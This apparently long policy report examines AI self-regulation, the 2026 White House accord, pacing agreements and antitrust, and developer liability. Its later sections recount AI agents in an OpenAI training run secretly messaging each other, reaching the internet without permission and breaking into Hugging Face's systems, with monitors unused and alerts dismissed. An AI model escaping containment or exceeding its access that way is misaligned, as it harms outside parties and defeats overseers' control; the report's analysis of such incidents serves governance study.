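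Williams and Freund reply that a pause would be a credible signal that the danger was serious, and might provoke the collective action that Anthropic wants. Reporting that the risk was unacceptable while defending the model's release would, in their view, cause less alarm. They also worry that other developers would cite Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without disclosing more in return. The index's reviewers, commenting on all four companies, described a "moving goalpost" and argued that the retreat had undermined safety frameworks generally.

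Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the new policy more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If the company had kept the promise and then used the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little to the risk, even when they added a lot. They preferred an open change of policy to a commitment the company would not keep, although they noted that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

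Anthropic's argument is hard to test, since it depends on how competitors would respond to a long pause and on how much the company's safety research is worth. Any leading developer could make the same argument, which supports the case for rules that bind all of them. Anthropic comes close to accepting this in its policy, where it concludes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must demonstrate safety and whether their arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should campaign harder for such rules if it believes its own reasoning.

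Anthropic has since strengthened the policy in some ways and weakened it in others. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report. In version 3.4, from July, Anthropic states that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations that its formal commitments do not cover, but it names no trigger. The same version requires Anthropic to show the complete risk report to at least 200 employees, whereas the February version promised it to all staff with ordinary clearance.

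### Cases in which companies held back

Developers have sometimes shown restraint when no law required it. The Future of Life Institute reports that in early 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, and in June it publicly released a successor, Fable 5, with added safeguards. The company also refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract.

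Even a company that wants to enforce its limits may not know whether customers respect them. According to the index, journalists asked Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but maintained that the use did not cross its red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

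Stopping development altogether is a more demanding test of voluntary commitments. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The institute points out that all three attached heavy conditions. Well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause.

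In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some training. From 20 September to 1 October, it unilaterally suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September shows that a leading developer can stop without waiting for the others. It is weaker evidence that pledges work, because OpenAI was responding to an incident in its own systems and decided for itself when to resume. The pause was also too short to show whether a company that stopped for months would fall behind, as Anthropic fears.

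### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The most recent pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, while OpenAI's training was still on hold. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* lists Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and, for OpenAI, Greg Brockman, not Sam Altman. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the first round of commitments in 2023, were not among the six.

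The accord is one page long and commits each company to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent it from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
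- An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company corrects what they find.

The first layer addresses the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face intrusion in July. The third goes beyond the 2023 commitments, which called for outsiders to probe a company's models but not to audit its controls. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Zuckerberg presented the accord as "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative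 Solution*).

A company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other because their businesses would suffer if something went wrong. All pledges depend on this reputational incentive, which works only if others can see what a company has done. Under the four layers, auditors report their findings to the company's own board, and the companies do not promise to publish them.

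Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single method of testing. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine. The accord requires auditors to be independent but does not define independence, so an auditor could rely on the developer for most of its income. By contrast, Anthropic's policy bars the organisations that review its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company, and warns against choosing any whose success depends entirely on working with developers.

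The accord has stronger provisions for checking than the frameworks that followed Seoul, but weaker ones for action. Its signatories promise to correct problems, but none of the four layers specifies a capability or level of risk at which they would withhold a model. A company could find that its model was dangerously good at designing pathogens, have an auditor confirm that its monitoring had worked properly, and still release the model without breaking the accord. The company's own framework might forbid the release, but the company can rewrite it.

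The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a turn towards lighter oversight. The accord leaves the examination of new models to the companies and the auditors they hire, whereas the voluntary review that Trump ordered in June put the government in charge.

Nobody can yet judge whether the signatories are keeping their commitments, because the first deadlines have not passed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the six companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance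 by the same day. The auditors may therefore start work before a company has settled the standards they are to judge it by.

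## When industries police themselves: chemicals, nuclear power and finance

The White House accord relies on rival companies to police one another. In principle, members of a group can inspect one another and shame or expel careless companies, a check that a single company's pledge lacks. Three older industries have tried this. American chemical makers wrote a code with no real penalties, nuclear operators set up their own inspectorate, and stockbrokers answer to a private body with legal power to fine them.

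### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so one firm's carelessness hurt the reputation of the others. The researcher Jennifer Nash found that trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

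The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted its code, Responsible Care, in October 1989 and required every member to follow it. The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and a decade after adopting the code the association had not expelled anyone.

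King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. They compared members' and non-members' releases of toxic chemicals, which American factories above a certain size must report to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. Their data covered 3,606 factories and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members, and they owned about a third of the factories.

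Raw totals of chemical releases would have been misleading because large plants release more than small ones and some chemicals are far more poisonous than others. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers emergency action. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release in a given year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that estimate. They averaged the scores of each company's plants to get a company score, which they tracked from year to year.

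Members of Responsible Care started out dirtier than other companies in the same lines of business and improved more slowly. After allowing for size, starting score and other differences, members' scores improved by 0.045 standard deviations a year less than non-members' scores. This gap is small, and it was no longer statistically significant when each company was compared only with itself over time, although that comparison relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care did not help than that it made matters worse.

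After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction in toxicity-weighted emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. Across the industry, these emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so the programme would have looked like a success without a comparison group. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public pressure at the companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more accurately, or had fewer easy improvements left to make.

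Their main explanation is that joining made dirty companies look the same to outsiders as clean ones, and nobody checked whether they then did the work membership required. The industry was also trying to protect its reputation rather than the environment, and an association can improve a reputation by changing public opinion without reducing emissions.

The industry had tightened the programme by 2002, replacing the old codes and adding a compulsory security programme that third parties verified, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concluded that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often use outsiders to check compliance.

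### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees judged INPO's self-regulation a surprising success. He called the operators hostages of each other because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Nuclear liability law would also make them share the cost.

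INPO sends teams to inspect every American nuclear plant. Devanney, a commentator who is scathing about government inspectors, attributes its success to using experienced plant operators who know where problems are likely to be. The plants pay for INPO. Membership is voluntary in theory, but he writes that a plant that refused its inspections would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

James Ellis, a former head of INPO, described how it holds plants to account. Inspectors write blunt reports and give each plant a numerical grade, which can affect what it pays for insurance. They brief the company's chief executive on their findings, and INPO also brings the industry's chief executives together at a conference. An executive whose plant has a poor grade therefore has to face people whose own businesses could be ruined by an accident there. INPO keeps the grades confidential, which helps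 plants to be candid but prevents the public from checking the results.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant, backs up INPO. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Every operator knew that INPO could call on the NRC, though INPO rarely needed to.

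The evidence that INPO succeeded is less rigorous than the evidence that Responsible Care failed. Every operator joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and the NRC was changing its own methods in the same years. A successful private inspectorate can also weaken the public regulator on which its own authority depends. *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) recounts how the NRC commissioned research in 1982 towards a standard for judging plant management. The industry resisted intrusive inspections, and by the mid-1980s the NRC was deferring to INPO instead.

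### FINRA and the stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit organisation that regulates thousands of American brokerage firms. It has far more legal power than INPO. A firm that trades securities with the public must generally belong to it. FINRA drafts rules for its members and submits them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, which normally invites public comment before deciding whether to approve them. FINRA's examiners inspect members' books and conduct. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel members that break the rules, and they can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

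Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, trace this hybrid to the aftermath of the 1929 stock market crash, when Congress created the SEC but recognised the exchanges as self-regulatory organisations under the SEC's supervision. In their view, private bodies supply technical knowledge, while the state supplies legitimacy, minimum standards and the power to license. Freedman leads Fathom, which promotes a similar model for AI in which states would license private auditors.

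### What made the difference

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Up to 160 chemical companies in the study | Every operator of an American nuclear plant | Thousands of brokerage firms |
| Who checks them | Each company checks itself | Experienced operators on INPO's teams | FINRA's examiners |
| Penalties | Expulsion, never used | Low grades, dearer insurance, referral to the NRC | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
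| Role of the state | No regulator enforced the code | The NRC can close a plant | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals |

A shared reputation gave both the chemical and nuclear industries a reason to organise, so it cannot explain why the nuclear programme worked better. Small numbers help, because a few dozen executives can know and shame one another, but FINRA relies on legal compulsion instead. The clearest difference is that Responsible Care had neither outside inspection nor a state agency ready to punish offenders. King and Lenox reached a similar conclusion by comparing it with INPO, proposing that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". Three cases cannot prove this, and King and Lenox warned against generalising from their own.

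### How frontier AI compares

AI developers share a reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face intrusion had happened to it, and acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. But nuclear operators had a stronger reason to help one another, because regulation limited competition between them, whereas an AI company may win customers when a rival is in trouble.

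The industry is also small enough for informal pressure, with only six companies in the White House accord. However, the accord does not include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, whereas INPO covered every American nuclear plant. In the earlier example of two rivals, each had an expected cost of $80 million if both took the precaution and $100 million if neither did, so an agreement to take it saves each of them $20 million. The agreement is worth having only if outsiders who skip the precaution take less than that in profit from each member.

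Foreign developers have little reason to accept rules that American companies wrote. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, dismissed the proposed slowdown as a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. An association could expel an open-weight developer, which lets anyone download its models, but neither the association nor the developer could recall the copies already in circulation.

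Inspection has begun, though it is less independent than INPO's. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. He reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators had started work by November. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. INPO is also funded by its members, but a nuclear plant that disliked its grade could not hire a more lenient inspector, whereas AI companies choose their own evaluators.

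AI self-regulation has almost no power to punish. The accord carries no penalties, and no insurer can put a developer out of business as nuclear insurers could a plant. It is also uncertain whether the government will step in. Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, but several bills in Congress would create new federal powers. Companies may behave well while those bills seem likely to pass. Hadfield and Freedman warn that the appearance of voluntary control can reduce political support for binding rules.

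On these criteria, the frontier AI industry in late 2026 is closer to Responsible Care than to INPO. It has more outside inspection than the chemical industry had at first, but its companies compete more fiercely than nuclear operators did, and it has no equivalent of the NRC.

### The calls to slow down

Besides setting standards for inspection, a stronger agreement between developers might limit how fast they build more capable models. In a statement signed in July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies acknowledged intense competitive pressure against slowing down alone and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

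On 4 September three state legislators asked AI companies to act without waiting for governments. Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois had each written an AI safety law for their state. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes their proposal, a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework that the developers would negotiate jointly and third parties would verify. The legislators did not consider it a substitute for legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond and thought the developers had the expertise and the duty to act first.

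Amodei published his essay eight days later and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and he feared that this process could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems. After the Hugging Face intrusion, he also worried that within six to twelve months a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over computers across the entire internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

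His plan had three steps: place outside evaluators inside each company, set common standards and limits on the pace of development among companies in democratic countries, and try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He did not propose to stop training models. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains how the second step might work. If a model showed a certain ability, such as breaking into software unaided at a given rate of success, its developer would have to pass agreed safety checks before developing it further. The companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, or the use of AI to improve AI.

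Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. The two governments that would matter most were hostile. The commentator Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping, China's leader, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

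### The legal limit on agreements between rivals

Even with political support, the second step could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight describes two ways courts judge such agreements. They treat some, such as price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

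A promise to slow development together could count as a limit on output under antitrust law, and a good motive would then probably not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had barred engineers from competing on price, claiming that cheap work would be dangerous, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. Holland & Knight think a court would treat companies much more favourably if they researched safety together but each set their own timetable.

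Companies also lack official guidance on which kinds of collaboration with competitors are lawful. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on such collaboration in December 2024 without replacing them. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for views on new guidelines in February 2026 but had issued none by July. The think tank ITIF, in *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), called the withdrawal a costly error and asked for safe harbours.

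Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the companies, or at least grant a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. His policy chief, Chris Lehane, then disclosed that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report, suggests the talks were about cooperation on safety rather than a general slowdown.

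On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions worth less. They want to represent other subscribers nationwide and are seeking an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

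In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) notes that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. Their complaint contains no leaked emails or secret minutes. They also use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and OpenAI's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. If courts accept that reasoning, companies will have a reason not to ask officials for permission.

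The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety. They object to a "shortcut" that replaces individual accountability with collective restraint (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). On that view, OpenAI's pause in September was lawful because it acted alone. The case is weakest on whether executives who publicly endorsed a proposal had actually agreed to anything, since none of them had promised a particular speed or date. A detailed pacing agreement of the kind the legislators wanted would remove that doubt and so be easier to attack in court.

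### Whether Congress should grant an exemption

Supporters of an exemption argue that fear of lawsuits discourages useful cooperation, and they share Anthropic's doubts about slowing down alone. The narrowest proposal, from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would protect companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Asianet Newsable reports that the proposal was part of Congress's annual defence bill by September. The measure would help developers warn each other of danger, but it would not let them agree on how fast to work.

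Opponents doubt that the companies are as public-spirited as their arguments suggest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing it. *The American Conservative* argues that the burdens of pacing would fall hardest on start-ups, which could not afford them as easily as established companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. These critics may be right about who would profit, but the danger could still be real. The subscribers suing the companies do not claim that it is imaginary.

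Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, rejected the idea at a hearing on 30 September. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, he answered "no, no, no" to an antitrust exemption, to letting companies write their own rules and to any further collusion. He wanted the companies to pay for the harm their AI agents cause, and accused executives of warning about the end of the world while avoiding responsibility for it.

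Most of the antitrust specialists whose answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though for more technical reasons. One noted that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that keep out competitors. Another feared that Congress would pass rules that the technology would soon make obsolete. Many preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies, including "business review letters", in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. Such a letter would suit joint testing or research, but it would offer less protection to an agreement to slow down, because it does not stop customers from suing.

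An antitrust exemption would also leave the weaknesses of self-regulation in place. Developers could make an agreement, but the exemption would not give anyone the power to inspect them, punish those who broke it, or bring in companies that refused to join. One of the Chamber's specialists therefore preferred regulation in advance. Amodei also wrote in September that regulating all American frontier developers would be the most effective way to set the pace, because it would cover unwilling companies. In November he proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI's role in improving itself. Companies that slowed down because a federal statute required it would not need an antitrust exemption.

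## What existing law makes AI developers pay for

People whom an AI developer injures can already sue it under tort law. American judges have made most of this law by deciding cases, and each state has its own version. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore expect that states may treat similar AI accidents differently, as they do with claims against gun makers.

### How a negligence claim works

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to make money, and it does so by breaking into strangers' bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. In this example from van der Merwe and colleagues, an account holder who sued the developer for negligence would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them an injury. The court would then set the damages.

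The duty is usually the easiest part because it is so broad, although it is narrower for emotional harm and damage to reputation.

To prove a breach, the account holder has to show that the developer was careless, for example by never testing how the model pursued open-ended goals or by releasing it after a test went badly. The developer holds most of the evidence, so the account holder would need a court order to see internal records and an expert to interpret them.

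The carelessness must have caused the theft, and the harm must have been foreseeable. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, explains that a developer cannot predict the exact steps an agent will take. Some scholars think it should be enough that failures of that general type were foreseeable. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but not that it settles how a court should divide fault between the developer and the user.

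A California law, AB 316, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The company can still argue that it took reasonable care or that somebody else was at fault.

If the account holder wins, damages normally cover the loss. A court can add punitive damages for especially reckless conduct.

### What counts as reasonable care

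Courts treat a company's failure to follow its industry's accepted safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If every other leading developer monitored its agents during hacking tests, a developer that didn't would have to explain why. A company that follows the custom can still be liable, because a court can find that the whole industry has been careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although carrying them was not the general custom in the industry.

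A company's own rules can also become evidence against it. Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a plan to stop taking her medication over about 25 days. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her parents' lawyers rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. Under the Model Spec, users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against giving regulated medical advice has lower authority. The lawyers argue this shows that OpenAI knew how to set a firm limit and chose not to set one for medication. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since withdrawn the model.

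Lawyers could use a safety framework in the same way after a catastrophe. If a developer had written that a model with a certain ability needed a certain safeguard, then released such a model without it, the document would show that the developer understood the danger and knew of a remedy. Courts generally treat internal rules as evidence of reasonable care, not as the legal standard, so breaking them would not decide the case. The risk of such a lawsuit gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly worry that companies may avoid investigating or recording risks in case the records later help a plaintiff.

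Breaking a statute can be more damaging, because a court may treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if legislators passed the statute to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred. Obeying the statute helps the company's defence but, by default, does not guarantee its success.

### Product liability and the Garcia case

Product liability focuses on the product a company sold rather than on the company's conduct. A plaintiff can argue that the design was unsafe or the warnings inadequate. In many states, the outcome still depends partly on what a reasonable maker would have done, although lawyers often call this liability strict. It also applies only to products, and as of 2024, the few courts that had considered software had mostly decided that it was not a product unless it was part of a physical object (van der Merwe et al., 2024).

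The best-known ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the companion app Character.AI in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. The company argued that its app was a service and that product liability did not cover "intangible content and ideas", according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about design defects, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

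Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025) explains that, under the same ruling, Google could be liable as a component maker because Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology and essential infrastructure to the app. If other courts agree, a frontier developer could be liable for harm from products that other companies build on its models. The article also reports that the judge rejected, at that stage, the defence that the First Amendment barred the claims. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, stressed that Character's two co-founders had to remain in the case personally.

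A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case this early assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. No jury tested Garcia's allegations. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. Google and Character.AI also agreed in principle to settle several similar lawsuits, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). A California judge handling claims against social media companies decided that their platforms were not products, but let negligence claims go ahead.

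### The cases against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. OpenAI published plans for better safeguards the same day. Lawsuits may therefore change what a developer does well before any judgment, although the publicity could also have prompted OpenAI's plans.

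In February 2026, a judge grouped *Raine v. OpenAI* with 11 other cases and put them on hold until the court assigned a trial judge (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The order was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether OpenAI was careless.

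Some later cases involve victims who were not using the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The executor of her estate alleges in a California lawsuit that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop a separate federal lawsuit over the same deaths, which can continue alongside the California case.

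Lawsuits over two mass shootings are closer to the kind of misuse that worries AI safety researchers. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three claims over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argued that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In the suits over the other shooting, in Canada, OpenAI disputes that it had to warn the authorities about a user. It told a California court in November that psychotherapists' duty to report credible threats should not apply to it (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

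A model that helped a terrorist make a pathogen would also have given information to someone who then committed a crime. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts increasingly ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the misuse. Developers' public warnings about biological weapons make foreseeability easier to prove. But courts have sometimes protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. If the Florida court issued a broad ruling accepting OpenAI's argument about factual information, victims of a biological attack could face the same obstacle. If it rejected the argument, victims would still have to prove that the developer's safeguards were inadequate.

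State governments have sued as well. Florida's complaint combines negligence and strict liability with consumer-protection claims that carry penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Eight more states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). For a company with millions of users, per-violation penalties could add up to more than the damages any single victim could win.

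### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Someone who stores explosives in a populated area must pay for the damage if they explode, however carefully they were stored. Courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how much harm it could do, how far care can reduce the risk, how useful it is and how common it is.

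Frontier AI development fits some of these criteria. Few companies do it, the harm could be very large, and nobody can reliably make a model behave as intended. But the activity has considerable social value, and courts rarely add to the list. They usually leave an activity to negligence law if reasonable care can make it safe enough. They also tend not to apply strict liability to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it or otherwise given up control, which would exclude many accidents with released models but not those during a developer's own testing.

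Weil argues in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that frontier developers should face strict liability, as keepers of wild animals do. A plaintiff would then not have to prove what reasonable care involves when training or containing a model, which the industry has not settled.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's fullest account of the July breach, describes several early warnings. In May, AI agents in a training run found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI made repairs in early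 July and restarted its hacking tests. The agents got out again and broke into Hugging Face's systems over the following days.

OpenAI was not running its monitors for dangerous reasoning on these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The company concluded that the incident "should never have occurred".

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the breach to law enforcement. It could claim the cost of this work, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he does not plan to sue.

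| Who could sue | Loss or harm | Legal theory | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Repairs, forensic work, staff time | Negligence, hacking laws, strict liability | Proving carelessness or intent, or persuading a court to extend strict liability |
| Owners of other accounts the agents entered | Misuse of the account, repairs | Negligence, hacking laws | The loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit |
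| Hugging Face's customers | Exposure of private data | Negligence by OpenAI or Hugging Face | Proving that their data leaked and that this harmed them |
| Investors in a breached company | Fall in the company's value | Misleading statements about security | Proving that a statement was false and caused the loss |
| State attorneys general | Danger to the public | Public nuisance, deception | Proving a continuing danger or a misleading promise |

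If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it could establish a duty by arguing that a test of hacking ability foreseeably endangers other people's computers. The dispute would mainly be about whether OpenAI breached that duty. Weil wrote in July that carelessness might be hard to prove, because reducing safeguards to measure a model's full abilities could be reasonable given what OpenAI knew. OpenAI's August account strengthens the claim considerably, because Hugging Face could now argue that OpenAI resumed testing after agents had already reached the internet. OpenAI could reply that the leaders handling the July repairs did not know the significance of those earlier events, and that the warnings look clearer in hindsight.

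Causation would be unusually easy to prove because OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers. OpenAI could still argue that nobody could have foreseen an unprecedented incident, but that defence will be weaker in future cases. The law professor Ryan Calo told AFP in *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". Damages could also be hard to recover, since many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. Hugging Face would need to show that the intrusion damaged its property or that an exception applied.

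Courts do not treat an AI system as an employee or as a person who can commit a tort, so a court could not hold OpenAI responsible for the agents as if they were employees. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, OpenAI would probably be liable even if it had hired and supervised that person carefully. With the agents, a negligence claim must concern what the company and its staff did. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports a similar point from the former federal official Aaron Rieke, who said that lawyers are pursuing the company rather than the model.

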